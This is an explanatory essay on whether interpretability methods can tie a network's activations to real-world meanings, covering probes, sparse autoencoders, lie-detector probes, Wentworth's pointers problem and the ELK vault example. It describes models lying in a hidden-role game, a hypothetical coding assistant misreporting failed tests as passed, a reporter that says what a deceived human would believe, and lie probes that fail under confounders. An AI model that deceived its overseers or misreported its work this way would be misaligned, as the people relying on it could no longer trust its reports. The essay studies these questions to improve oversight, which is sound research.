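# Can interpretability methods connect a neural network's internal representations to real-world meanings?

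## What it means to say that an activation stands for something

Interpretability is the study of what neural networks learn and why they produce the outputs they do. In its mechanistic branch, researchers record a network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, and look for recurring patterns that might explain its behaviour. They give these patterns names such as "Golden Gate Bridge", "positive sentiment" and "deception". In doing so, they claim that a pattern of numbers is linked to something in the world, and much of the field's promise as a safety tool depends on that link. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recall that between 2016 and 2019 researchers built a rich catalogue of the information present in networks. They warn that working out what follows from the presence of that information still takes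 care.

### Activations, directions and latent variables

A language model turns each piece of its input text into a list of numbers. Each layer of the network computes a new list from the previous one, and the last layer produces a probability for each possible next word. The list a layer computes for a given input is that layer's activation. In a large model it has thousands of entries, and researchers picture it as an arrow in a space with one dimension per entry.

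They once hoped that single entries, the outputs of single neurons, would each correspond to one recognisable thing. Some do. Many researchers now think that larger models spread most patterns over many entries, so that the unit to look for is a direction in the space. Reading a direction takes one operation, the dot product: multiply the matching entries and add up the results. Take a layer with only three entries and the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). An input whose activation is (2, 1, −1) scores

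0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × (−1) = 2.0

and an input whose activation is (0.5, −1, 3) scores 0.3 − 0.8 + 0 = −0.5. With a cut-off at 1, a researcher would say that the pattern is present in the first input and absent from the second.

A probe does this calculation with a direction and cut-off fitted to labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained on the activations of the first. It learns a large dictionary of directions without labels, and people or another language model name them afterwards. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes a dictionary of about 34 million directions for Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. The highest scores for one direction were almost all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge.

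Researchers call such a direction a "feature", but they sometimes call the bridge a feature too. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recommends a distinction that philosophers already use, between a vehicle (the internal state that does the representing) and its content (what the state is about). It is clearer to use "feature" only for the vehicle. The score of 2.0 describes the vehicle, but nobody could tell from the three numbers alone whether its content is bridges, tourist attractions or San Francisco.

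A latent variable is an unobserved quantity that an observer's model uses to explain what they observe. The bias of a die is a standard example, since someone who sees a die come up six far too often explains the rolls by a bias they can't see. The alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell build on this example in *Why Care About Natural Latents?*. Alice models a series of numbers as rolls of one biased die, while Bob models the same numbers with a big, complicated neural network. They offer nearly the same odds on any bet about the numbers, but the inside of Bob's model may look nothing like a die with a bias. Alice and Bob may then differ in their ontologies, the sets of concepts into which they divide the world. A person and a language model that predicts human text very well could differ in the same way. Deception is also a latent variable, because people don't observe it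 directly but infer it from what a speaker said, believed and wanted.

### Correlation, use and aboutness

Someone who says that an activation "represents" deception may mean only that it correlates with deception over some set of inputs. They may mean that the network uses the activation, so that changing it would change the output. Or they may mean that the activation is about deception, the way a sentence or a map is about something. People often treat these claims as the same, although each needs its own evidence.

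An activation can correlate with several things at once. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of cells in the visual cortex that respond where a bright patch meets a dark one. The activity of such a cell correlates with an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects and a bit of texture, and the correlation gives no reason to prefer one of these as what the activity represents. Correlation also isn't enough to make something a representation. Smoke, for example, indicates fire without representing it (*What does it mean to represent?*, 2022). A probe that is right 99% of the time on its test set establishes only a correlation on that kind of data.

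The toy layer shows why this is little evidence that the network uses the information. If the next layer computes its output from the third entry alone, moving the activation (2, 1, −1) five units along the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) gives (5, 5, −1) and raises the score on that direction from 2.0 to 7.0. The output doesn't change, because the third entry is still −1. A probe could therefore be correct on every input and still read off something that has no effect on the network's behaviour. Baker and colleagues make the same point about decoding studies in neuroscience, which can show that information is present in a format the brain could use but not that the brain does use it. To establish use, researchers intervene by changing the activation and observing the output. Templeton and colleagues accordingly required that a label's concept be reliably present when the feature is active and that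 changing the feature produce relevant behaviour.

A feature can pass both tests and still have the wrong label. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of using a map of Toronto to soak up spilled milk. The map has a causal effect on the spill, but its information about streets plays no part in that effect. A person would have to navigate with the map to use that information. Similarly, pushing a model's activations along a "deception" direction might make the model ignore its instructions or write fiction. Some of the resulting text would be false, and the experimenter would take this as confirmation of the label.

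An activation that is about something can also misrepresent it. People sometimes see faces in electrical outlets, and Baker and colleagues suppose, for the sake of argument, that a brain region responds to such outlets exactly as it does to faces. If correlation alone determines what the response means, it means "face or face-like object" and is never mistaken. Responding to an outlet is an error only if the region's job is to pick out faces, and philosophers disagree about what could give it that job. Interpretability researchers face the same choice. If a deception direction scores high on a novelist's villain, the score alone can't establish whether this is a false alarm or a correct detection, because that depends on which account of the direction's content is used.

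### A direction labelled "deception"

Suppose a researcher finds a direction that scores high when the prompt tells a model to lie and low when the prompt tells it to be honest, and labels the direction "deception". The direction might track the word "lie", text about lying, a character in the text who lies, or the model asserting something that it internally treats as false. Six invented inputs show when these interpretations predict the same score and when they predict different ones.

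| What the model reads or writes | The word "lie" | The topic of lying | A character who lies | The model asserts what it treats as false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told to play a dishonest person and lie about the capital of France, it answers "Lyon" | high | high | high | high |
| Told to be truthful about the capital of France, it answers "Paris" | low | low | low | low |
| "The sheep lie in the shade" | high | low | low | low |
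| An accurate summary of the law on perjury | low | high | low | low |
| A scene, written on request, in which a thief gives a guard a false name | low | low | high | low |
| A coding assistant reports that the tests passed, though internally it treats them as having failed | low | low | low | high |

Several research groups have trained probes on pairs much like those in the top two rows. Every reading gets a perfect score on a test set of such pairs, so researchers can't use accuracy to tell the readings apart. They can do so with pairs like those in the lower rows, but someone has to write those pairs deliberately.

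Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier probes in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They had language models answer factual questions both as the ordinary assistant and as a persona such as a flat-earther or a Ptolemaic astronomer. They scored the probes by AUROC, on which 1 means the probe ranks every truthful answer above every false one, 0.5 is chance and 0 is a complete reversal. Most probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B. But the truthful answers all came under one system prompt (the standing instruction that opens a conversation) and the false ones under others, so a probe could score well by detecting which prompt was used. When the team used the persona's prompt for both kinds of answer, one probe's score fell from 0.86 to 0.44 and another's from 0.90 to 0.33.

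Another test separated truth from obedience. The instruction asked for an answer in square brackets, but the right answer came in round brackets and the wrong answer in square ones. All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance, the lowest at 0.03, and the exception gave reversed results on other tests. Much of what had looked like a signal of truth was therefore a signal of compliance, a reading the table does not include. The team then trained a probe on data that included false answers that obeyed instructions, and this probe scored at least 0.976 on every test on the same model. They expect that other confounders remain. On Gemma 4 31B, one of the earlier probes scored almost perfectly on the obedience test and two similar ones, but only 0.17 when both answers appeared under the persona's prompt.

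However, *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that the kind of fact in the training statements explained only 2.5% of the variance in probe performance, and interprets its probes as detecting intent rather than content-specific patterns. This result suggests that the probes are not tied to one kind of fact. By itself, it doesn't rule out that they detect compliance, because the training contrast still depended on an instruction, which in the honest case was to pretend to be an honest person.

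Features from sparse autoencoders can fail in a different way. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) had models play a hidden-role game that rewards a player for lying about its party. Features with automatic labels such as "deception and betrayal" mostly stayed inactive while the models lied. Turning down such features in Llama 3.3 70B did not stop the lies, although turning down a banana feature did stop talk of bananas. One would expect this if the labels described deception as a topic rather than the act of deceiving. The samples were small, and the team calls its findings preliminary.

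A safety auditor needs the reading in the last column, because the auditor wants to know whether the model is misleading the people who rely on it. A detector of the topic would flag the perjury summary and miss the failed tests. When Templeton and colleagues published features for lying and deception, they similarly warned that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things.

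Even that reading does not exactly fit the auditor's purpose. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) is concerned with strategic deception, which it defines as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to bring something about. A model can state a known falsehood without such an aim, and it can also deceive by leaving things out, as Williams and colleagues note of people. Smith and colleagues still consider known falsehood a promising target, since it should be much easier to elicit, but detecting it requires knowing what the model believes, which they found hard to determine. In one example, Google's model Gemini was given the role of a secret service agent. When the President asked about a security breach, it gave a false assurance and described itself snapping to attention. A widely used honesty benchmark would mark the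 reply as dishonest, but the researchers doubt that the model took the situation to be real. In another example, they told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. It maintained this so firmly that they think the prompt had changed its belief, in which case the false statement was sincere.

Von Klinski and colleagues stipulate that a lie is a statement that contradicts what the model consistently says as the default assistant with no incentive to lie. Under this definition, the flat-earther's answers count as lies. The definition is useful for keeping false content away from users, but less useful for detecting intent. Labelling is hard under any definition. When Anthropic had an AI judge with complete information about the true facts review candidate examples of deception, about a quarter of the labels changed.

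### The "conceptually easy" task and the "conceptually harder" one

Wentworth and Lorell, in *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, draw a related distinction between two kinds of interpretability. The "conceptually easy" kind reduces a network to a simpler equivalent circuit. It is easy in the sense that the goal is clear, though the work can be enormous. A current example is OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*, which describes language models trained with the vast majority of their weights forced to zero, so that each neuron has only a few dozen connections and the circuits should be easier to follow. The "conceptually harder" kind maps things inside the network to the things outside it that they represent, especially things that people also represent. Wentworth and Lorell think most of the value for alignment lies in this second kind.

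The toy layer's output is a function of the third entry. Writing out that function completes the easy task but does not reveal what the third entry stands for. Predictive success does not reveal this either. *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025) describes a triangle of network, human interpretation and reality, and points out that accuracy connects the network to reality without requiring any interpretation. Wentworth and Lorell allow that there might in principle be no faithful mapping between a human's concepts and a network's, though they do not expect this.

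The line is less sharp in practice than they make it sound. Williams and colleagues say that searching for features is already an attempt to explain behaviour by what internal states represent. That would put much everyday interpretability work on the harder side of the line, whether or not it succeeds in explaining behaviour that way.

Wentworth and Lorell think the main problem is establishing how a network's internals map to the world, and they propose doing so with natural latents, a mathematically defined class of latent variables. Researchers with a pragmatic orientation, one of six that Barez and colleagues distinguish, judge their methods by results on proxy tasks for safety. By that standard, a label is good enough if the work that uses it succeeds. Many philosophers of representation think content depends on some further fact, but they disagree about which. It might be how the system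 uses a state, for example, or how the system's internal structure matches the world's. Smith and colleagues say a model has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief to it predicts its behaviour, and they accept that there may be no deeper truth about exactly which belief it has. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true division into parts, and would judge each proposed division by how well it helps researchers explain, predict and control the network.

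## The case that real-world meaning is the central problem for safety

*Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* calls faithful, robust translation between a network's concepts and human ones the central challenge of interpretability. Wentworth sets out the argument for this view at length in *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023). His argument combines four claims:

1. Safety work has to find or change what a system represents about things like people, harm and truth.
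2. This takes an exact description both of the structure in the network and of the thing it stands for.
3. The units that are easy to measure need not be the units that the network uses.
4. A rough label is harmless if it stays roughly right everywhere, but dangerous if it breaks down in some situations.

### Retargeting the search

Wentworth's own plan shows how much could depend on labeling a concept correctly. *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* assumes that a capable AI contains a general-purpose search process, which takes a goal and looks for plans to achieve it. It also assumes the natural abstraction hypothesis, that many kinds of minds learning in the same environment come to use largely the same concepts. Researchers would find the AI's concept of whatever they want it to aim at, such as the user's intention, then find the search process and rewire it to make that concept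 its goal. Wentworth calls this retargeting the search. It would remove the inner alignment problem, the risk that training for one goal produces a system that pursues another, because researchers would set the goal directly.

Mislabeling a concept would then give the AI the wrong goal. If researchers took a concept to be "what the user intends" when it was really "what the user will approve of", they would have built a very capable AI that flatters its users. Wentworth expects that researchers would usually have to combine several of the AI's concepts to form a target, and that they would have to repeat the rewiring during training. He doesn't think the method is robust enough for a superintelligence, because somebody still has to choose the right target and a slightly wrong one could be fatal.

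The critics who replied to Wentworth mostly doubted the search process. One argued that training selects for efficiency, which favours rules of thumb specialised to a goal. The chess engine Stockfish, for example, combines search with heuristics for winning. Neither those heuristics nor its table of solved endgames would help someone who wanted it to get as many pawns as possible on the board. Wentworth answered that a good search process can generate heuristics for new goals by dropping some of the constraints. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance, which is a usable guide between any two points. He added that people take on new goals all the time, citing a colleague who had built a prototype office, found housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipped books abroad in time for Christmas. His main critic came to accept the proposed design as plausible but still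 expected search to play a minor part in real systems.

The same critic argued that other safety schemes can use weaker interpretability than retargeting can. In a debate between two AIs, for example, one might point to active neurons as a sign that its opponent is thinking about making pathogens. *Is Interpretability All We Need?* proposes a more modest tool, a warning light that comes on whenever a language model is simulating a villain. The light may stay on throughout a superhero comic script, as long as it also comes on if a villain appears in the planning of a disarmament conference. These uses still depend on a link between activations and the world, so they support Wentworth's first claim, but they can tolerate many more errors than retargeting can.

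### The pointers problem

In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth argues that engineers can't avoid human concepts by training an AI on something measurable, such as people's ratings. For example, a person might rank possible worlds based on pictures an AI shows them from each. One world has a genocide in an obscure country, but the pictures don't show it, so the person ranks that world as highly as a peaceful one. In another world, some of the pictures are news photographs of mass graves, and the person ranks it low. From these rankings, the AI may infer that people want genocides kept out of the news.

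Suppose the person values a world at 100 if it contains no genocide and at 0 if it does, and thinks that 1% of peaceful-looking worlds conceal one. They will rate every peaceful-looking world at 0.99 × 100 = 99 and every world with visible graves at 0. The AI can raise a rating from 0 to 99 either by preventing the killings or by hiding them, so the ratings give it no reason to choose prevention.

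The person instead wanted people they will never meet to actually be alive and well. Strangers, friends and trees are latent variables in a person's model of the world, inferred from sights and sounds. Wentworth argues that human values take these latent variables as inputs, and that those values concern the true state of the tree, not anyone's estimate of it. To help with such values, an AI needs to know what in the world, or in its own model of the world, corresponds to the person's variable "tree". Finding this correspondence is called the pointers problem. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* adds that the AI would have to connect its own goals to the corresponding structure, not just record how people use the word.

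Asking people to rank the AI's possible actions doesn't avoid the problem. People can't foresee all the consequences, and some actions may not fit into their model of the world, just as genetic engineering would not have fitted into a premodern thinker's. Observing their behaviour doesn't solve it either. Someone can care about the happiness of people whom none of their choices will ever affect, so we can't infer from their choices how much they care.

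Some pointers have no referent. A person may want ghosts to be happy, and there may be no fact that would satisfy this wish. Wentworth argues that an AI that adopts the person's model may predict the world badly, but if it uses a better model, the variables that the person cares about may not exist there. He is more hopeful about trees. "Tree" picks out a pattern that recurs in many places, and examining one tree gives information about others, so even an alien with a very different model could recognise the pattern. Natural latents are his attempt to express this observation mathematically.

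Wentworth develops the problem for an idealised reasoner who maximises expected utility, which no human does. Most of the problem remains without this assumption, because it depends only on people caring about things they can't observe. The hopeful part of the argument would also require concepts like "harm" and "friend" to work the way "tree" does.

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), approaches a similar problem differently. In its example, engineers train a model, the predictor, to predict what cameras and other sensors will show after a given series of actions. A planning algorithm then looks for actions whose predicted video looks good. Some of these actions might tamper with the cameras. The predicted video would look normal, but the predictor's activations could contain information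 about the tampering, since this helps to predict the video.

ARC's standard example is a diamond in a vault. The engineers want to know whether the diamond is safe, so they train a second model, the reporter, to answer questions from the predictor's activations. People supply the training answers for scenes simple enough for them to understand what happened. One possible reporter, the direct translator, answers with the predictor's information about the diamond. Another, the human simulator, predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. The four scenes below show where their answers differ.

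| What happens | What the camera shows | Training answer to "Is the diamond there?" | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters the vault | the diamond | yes | yes | yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | an empty stand | no | no | no |
| A thief takes the diamond and feeds the camera a false picture | the diamond | none that people can check | no | yes |
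| A fault makes the camera show an empty stand, though the diamond is there | an empty stand | none that people can check | yes | no |

If all the training scenes resemble the first two rows, both reporters answer every question correctly, however many scenes there are. If the training data included a scene like the third row, a deceived human would write "yes", and training would penalise the direct translator for answering correctly. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* makes the same point about language models, arguing that training does not reward true answers over answers the questioner believes are true.

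*Prizes for ELK proposals* describes the two reporters as two ways to connect the predictor's Bayes net to the human's. A Bayes net is a set of variables with a record of how each depends on others. The direct translator maps the predictor's variables for what happened in the vault to the human's. The human simulator maps only the observations, here the video, and then uses the human's net to draw a conclusion about the diamond. Its answer therefore omits anything the predictor has registered that a human would not infer from the video. *ARC's first technical report*, the Center's announcement of the work, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

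The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss a strategy for telling the reporters apart. Two worlds can produce identical pictures even though the diamond is safe in one, while in the other a thief has taken it and hacked the camera. The strategy rewards reporters whose answers depend on what is really happening, which counts against the human simulator because it has to give the same answer in both worlds. But a reporter that says the diamond isn't safe whenever anyone has touched the camera would also earn the reward, even though it would be wrong after a harmless repair. The strategy therefore favors reporters that respond to hidden facts without establishing which fact their answers are about.

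The vault thought experiment shows that a reporter can correctly answer every question people can check and still have learned the wrong meaning. The lie detectors that had learned to recognise compliance are a small real example. The thought experiment describes a worst case, and it doesn't predict which kind of reporter would result from training.

### Ground truth and True Names

If accuracy on checkable cases can't confirm a label, researchers need another standard. In a post about evaluating interpretability methods, Jessica Rumbelow complained that there was none. Suppose one method indicates that a network recognises cats by their ears and whiskers, while another indicates that it uses eyes and tails. Sounding sensible is no evidence for either account, because the network needn't recognise cats the way a person would. Rumbelow proposed testing methods on small models that researchers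 already understand completely.

Wentworth replied that this covered about half of the issue. Nobody would know, he said, whether a method that worked on a toy model would also work on the more complicated structures of the real world, and researchers had yet to say what a good ground truth would look like. He argued that interpreting something means interpreting it *as* something, so the ground truth for a method that looks for representations of cars is an exact account of what a car is. He calls such an account a True Name. Toy models have good ground truths because the True Names are already known. For instance, a researcher who finds that a small network does clock arithmetic with Fourier components can rely on mathematicians' definitions of both.

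*Why Agent Foundations?* defines a True Name as a mathematical formulation that keeps working when someone optimises hard against it. Wentworth's example is a device that must not leak its internal signals by radio. An engineer might require zero correlation between the internal signal and the radio signal. Suppose, for instance, that the internal signal is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and that the radio signal is its square. The correlation is zero because the positive and negative values cancel, but an eavesdropper can still tell whether the internal signal is 0. Mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another, is about 0.92 bits, out of the 1.58 bits in the internal signal. If the engineer had required zero mutual information, no eavesdropper could have learned anything about the internal signal from the radio signal, whatever method they used.

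A good definition of a concept should also agree with the rest of what people mean by it. Wentworth would test this by proving, and confirming by experiment, that whatever satisfies the definition has the other properties people expect. He also wants the human side of the translation to be in mathematics or code, because with an English label somebody must still check that the reader's understanding of the words matches what the network represents.

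Another participant in the discussion of Rumbelow's post worried that a tool would need a deep understanding of how reality works to determine when an interpretation holds, and automating that seemed as hard as building general intelligence. He suspected that he had asked for too much, because surely useful interpretability doesn't require an artificial general intelligence. Wentworth agreed about the need to understand reality, but his account of ground truth breaks that need into parts. Someone looking for cars needs the True Name of cars, and someone looking for an optimiser inside a network needs the True Name of optimisation.

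This makes the demand smaller but doesn't show that anyone can meet it. Wentworth said only that the True Name of a car presumably depends on some version of natural abstraction. Words that include a value judgement look even harder to define. One reader of his 2023 plan gave the example of "contamination". People don't say that a pinch of salt contaminated their chips if they like the result, so a definition has to refer to somebody's preferences. Wentworth thought that it could refer to the speaker's goals without spelling them out. The reader agreed that this was enough for understanding the word, but not for an AI meant to pursue something like "flourishing", which would have to know what those goals are. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, written by someone who began studying the mathematics of natural latents in 2026, says that the mathematics has too few worked examples and that its equations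 are too vaguely linked to the concepts.

Wentworth admits that engineering has sometimes succeeded without True Names. Markets and reputations produced good nails long before anyone had a mathematical theory of either, and one-time pad encryption was plainly secure before anyone could prove it. But people also got markets and encryption wrong many times, often with disastrous results. He expects that with a powerful AI, people would discover their mistake too late. The case for exact descriptions therefore rests on the harm an unnoticed mistake could do, and it is weaker for systems whose failures are visible and recoverable.

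### "We Don't Get To Choose The Ontology"

On the network's side of the translation, Wentworth starts from ROME, a technique that edits what a language model has stored by making a small change to its weights. The change is "low-rank", meaning it acts along only one or a few directions. Researchers look for low-rank components that seem to match a human concept and then adjust them. Wentworth complains that these components inevitably turn out to be polysemantic, responding to several unrelated things. He thinks researchers should expect this when they have picked the wrong units.

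Suppose a layer with two neurons represents "cat" along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and "car" along (0.8, −0.6), and a picture of either one produces the matching vector as its activation. The first neuron responds to both pictures, so someone who assumes that single neurons are the units of representation may conclude that the network is disorganized. Projecting the activation onto each direction instead gives a score of 1 for the matching concept and 0 for the other.

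Directions can be the wrong choice too. If a network stored the seven days of the week as evenly spaced points on a circle, Tuesday and Sunday would each score 0.62 along the direction for Monday, compared with 1 for Monday itself. Wentworth counts neurons, low-rank components and directions as simple structures that somebody chose because they were easy to measure. His slogan, "We Don't Get To Choose The Ontology", means that the right way to divide up a network depends on the network and its training environment, and researchers have to discover it. When a reader asked whether this criticism extended to dictionary learning, the technique behind sparse autoencoders, Wentworth replied that he hadn't paid enough attention to it to answer confidently.

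Wentworth believes that a system often looks hopelessly complex because someone has described it in the wrong terms, as when a modeller represents a network as a decision tree and needs an absurdly large tree. He used to think, as many people do, that the world is endlessly complicated and that no division will ever be clean. Biology changed his mind, because evolved cells turned out to contain a great deal of structure that people can understand. He also appeals to physics. Collisions between gas molecules amplify any uncertainty about their motion, so before long only a few quantities, such as the total energy, still help predict what the gas will do. A superintelligence with slightly imperfect measurements would be left with the same few quantities as a human physicist.

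Even simple examples like the cats and cars show that convenient units may be the wrong ones. The argument also makes a more ambitious claim, that there is a right division for researchers to discover and that people will recognise its parts. The gas example fits this claim well, but another reader of the plan pointed out that a fish's fin and a dolphin's flipper do much the same job with different parts. A fish moves its fin with muscles inside its body, whereas a flipper contains finger bones and muscles of its own. So an environment can favour a function without determining how the organism is divided up inside.

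*An Ontology of Representations*, a post from February 2026, questions the wider assumption that reality has natural divisions that every sufficiently capable intelligence must find. A commenter on *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) objects that "love" and "humor" may be natural concepts for humans because of how human minds work, but much less natural for an AI with a different design. If that is right, the hypothesis could hold for trees and gases but fail for several of the concepts that matter most to safety.

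### When a rough label is good enough

Wentworth's demand for robustness allows for approximation. One commenter on *Why Agent Foundations?* objected that nobody can confirm that mutual information is exactly zero, and that in a physical system it never will be. Wentworth replied that an approximate measure is a problem only when it stops being even approximately right in a new situation.

He supports this with a short piece of mathematics. Let v be the true value of an option and p a proxy for it, and suppose that the two never differ by more than ε. Let a be the option that scores highest on the proxy and b the option that is truly best. Then

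v(a) ≥ p(a) − ε ≥ p(b) − ε ≥ v(b) − 2ε

The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle one holds because a has the highest proxy score. The loss from choosing by the proxy is therefore at most 2ε. If the proxy is never off by more than 1 point on a 100-point scale, the loss is at most 2 points.

The argument depends on the word "never". Suppose a proxy is within 1 point of the true value for 999 options out of 1,000, but scores the last one at 90 when its true value is 30. If the best option is worth 85, the proxy scores it at 86 at most, so someone who maximises the proxy picks the bad option and loses 55 points, even though the average error is at most about 1.06 points. Wentworth tells a story about a Soviet factory that made tiny, useless nails when planners rewarded the number of nails, and big lumps of steel when they rewarded total weight instead. Each measure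 had been a reasonable guide until the factory began to optimise for it.

*The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* takes the stricter position that an approximate value function is almost never good enough. The two positions are compatible if approximate value functions rarely have a small error everywhere. The accuracy figures that interpretability researchers publish don't show that the error is small everywhere, because they are averages over a test set and the guarantee requires a limit on the worst-case error.

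Wentworth extends the point from values to labels as a general rule, but the proof covers only cases where someone maximises a score, such as retargeting the search. A monitor that only reads activations is at less risk unless something, such as training against the monitor, pushes the system towards inputs where the label fails. But a label can also fail without such pressure. Two of the lie detectors failed when von Klinski and colleagues put true and false answers under the same prompt.

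### Requirements for the tools

In 2022 Wentworth listed what interpretability would have to achieve to stay useful through a sudden jump in an AI's abilities. The tools would have to keep working, without a large new investment each time, when developers change the architecture or training method and when the system revises its own ontology. They would have to link internal structures to things people understand, which could be mathematical, such as a search process, or ordinary objects in the world, and the link would have to be more than a loose correlation. Researchers would also need some guarantee that no important or dangerous thinking happens outside the structures the tools recognise. He also warned that understanding each of 100 parts separately isn't the same as understanding the system they form. If it were, networks would be easy to understand, because individual neurons and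 weights are very simple.

Correct meanings alone can't guarantee that a network does no thinking elsewhere, because they may not cover everything it represents. An auditor could have the right label for every feature that a tool finds and still miss a plan that the network stores in some other form. Wentworth's answer was that natural abstractions summarise all the information that matters at a distance, so a system would gain no capability by thinking in other terms. This is plausible for a system that reasons about a gas, but it is a conjecture for a network that reasons about people, and it depends on the ambitious version of his claim about ontology.

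In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, he keeps the plan in outline and describes natural latents as a major foothold, but reports that he has yet to find the next one. The mathematics reveals a lot about what information a system needs to pass around, but much less about how to represent it. He writes that how a network comes to represent the structure of an environment is a wide open question.

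## How current methods attach meanings to activations

Most interpretability researchers label activations without first settling on an exact definition of the concept, such as a car or a lie. They propose a meaning for one pattern at a time, derive a prediction from it, and keep the label if the prediction holds. They may predict which inputs produce the pattern, or how altering it changes the output. On this view a label is a hypothesis, and a mistaken label is a reason to run a better test. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes the field as a cycle in which new evidence leads researchers to revise earlier claims. It also warns that each kind of result supports only a limited conclusion.

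### Probes

With a probe, the label exists before anyone looks at the network. A researcher chooses a property, such as whether a film review is positive, and collects reviews that people have already marked for it. The researcher then runs the network on each review, records the activation h at a chosen layer and word, and fits a direction w and an offset b so that

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

comes out close to 1 for positive reviews and close to 0 for negative ones. Finally, the researcher scores the probe on reviews that played no part in the fitting. A high score establishes that a simple formula can recover people's marks from the activations, on texts of that kind. The name "positive sentiment" comes entirely from whoever marked the reviews. If they were really responding to politeness, the probe will pick up politeness.

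A probe can also succeed by learning the task itself. Suppose a probe sorts words into nouns and verbs with 97% accuracy. Activations usually reveal which word the network has just read, so the probe may simply have memorised a list of nouns. To test for this, researchers use a control task, in which they give every word an arbitrary label, perhaps by tossing a coin, keep that label wherever the word appears, and train the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the labels are arbitrary, success on them reflects the probe's capacity to memorise. If the probe scores 95% on the control task, the original 97% is weak evidence that the network represents parts of speech. If it scores 60%, most of the 37-point gap probably comes from the way the network organises its activations.

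Even a large gap does not show that the network uses the property. In the toy layer, for example, the output did not depend on the direction that the probe used. Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which models encoded linguistic properties that their training task did not require, and others in which a probe's accuracy poorly predicted how much the information affected the model's behaviour. This can happen partly because a network computes its activations from the input, so information about the input can remain in them even if no later layer uses it.

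### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only what somebody thought to label. With a sparse autoencoder, the directions come first and the labels afterwards. The SAE takes an activation h and computes a long list of scores z, one for each direction in its dictionary. None of the scores is negative and most are zero. It then adds up the directions in proportion to their scores to get an approximation ĥ. Training adjusts the dictionary to make this sum small:

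‖h − ĥ‖² + α × (penalty on z)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its approximation. The penalty discourages using many directions at once, and α sets its strength. In a common version, the penalty is the sum of the scores. For example, a dictionary with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) reproduces the activation (1.2, 1.6) exactly with scores of 1.2 and 1.6, which add up to 2.8. A dictionary with the direction (0.6, 0.8) also reproduces it exactly, with a single score of 2. Both errors are zero, so training favours the second dictionary because its penalty is smaller. Many newer SAEs have no such penalty and keep only a fixed number of the highest scores, such as 32 or 64.

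Researchers have to label features in a separate step, because nothing in this calculation refers to language or the world. They run the network over a large body of text, collect passages on which a feature scores highly, and ask a language model to describe what the passages have in common. They then score the description. In detection scoring, a language model reads the description and a mixture of passages and tries to pick out the ones that activate the feature. In a variant called fuzzing, certain words in the passages are marked, and the language model judges whether those words activated the feature. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports an average detection score of 0.72 out of 1 for two dictionaries of about 32,000 features each. One description, of percent signs that mark proportions or rates, scored 0.95.

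A high score shows that the description helps a language model predict which passages activate the feature, but not whether the network uses the feature. It also can't distinguish between two descriptions that fit the sampled passages equally well. For example, if a "lying" feature also responds to passages about sheep lying in the shade, the score will reflect this only if the sample includes such passages.

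### The same activations, a different dictionary

If an SAE found the network's own units, a second SAE trained on the same activations should find them again. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on one layer of a small language model, Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random seed that set the starting weights. An algorithm then paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. A pair counted as shared if its cosine similarity was at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular) for both the weights that detect the feature and the weights that write it back.

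The two SAEs shared only 42% of their features. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Even among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others. Some unshared features had excellent descriptions. One was described as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and it scored 0.87. The feature matched to it in the other SAE was almost perpendicular to it and responded to characters inside longer words. A good description therefore does not guarantee that another training run would find the same feature. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations rather than a complete list of the features a model truly uses.

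*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports more agreement among 96 SAEs trained on GPT-2. On average, a feature from one SAE reappeared in about 75% of the others. Many "stable" features reappeared nearly every time, while a smaller group of "unstable" ones almost never did. The models and dictionary sizes differ, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, and Paulo and Belrose had also seen more overlap in smaller dictionaries. In the newer work, removing stable features damaged the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features tended to respond to surface details such as punctuation and fragments of words. GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy from their descriptions alone.

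Different runs placed the unstable features in much the same region of activation space, so the features were not just noise. For example, one SAE might learn the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), while another learns (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (2/3, −1/3, 2/3) and (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3). Both sets span the same three-dimensional space, but no direction in one has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any direction in the other. With a cut-off of 0.7, all three features would count as missing.

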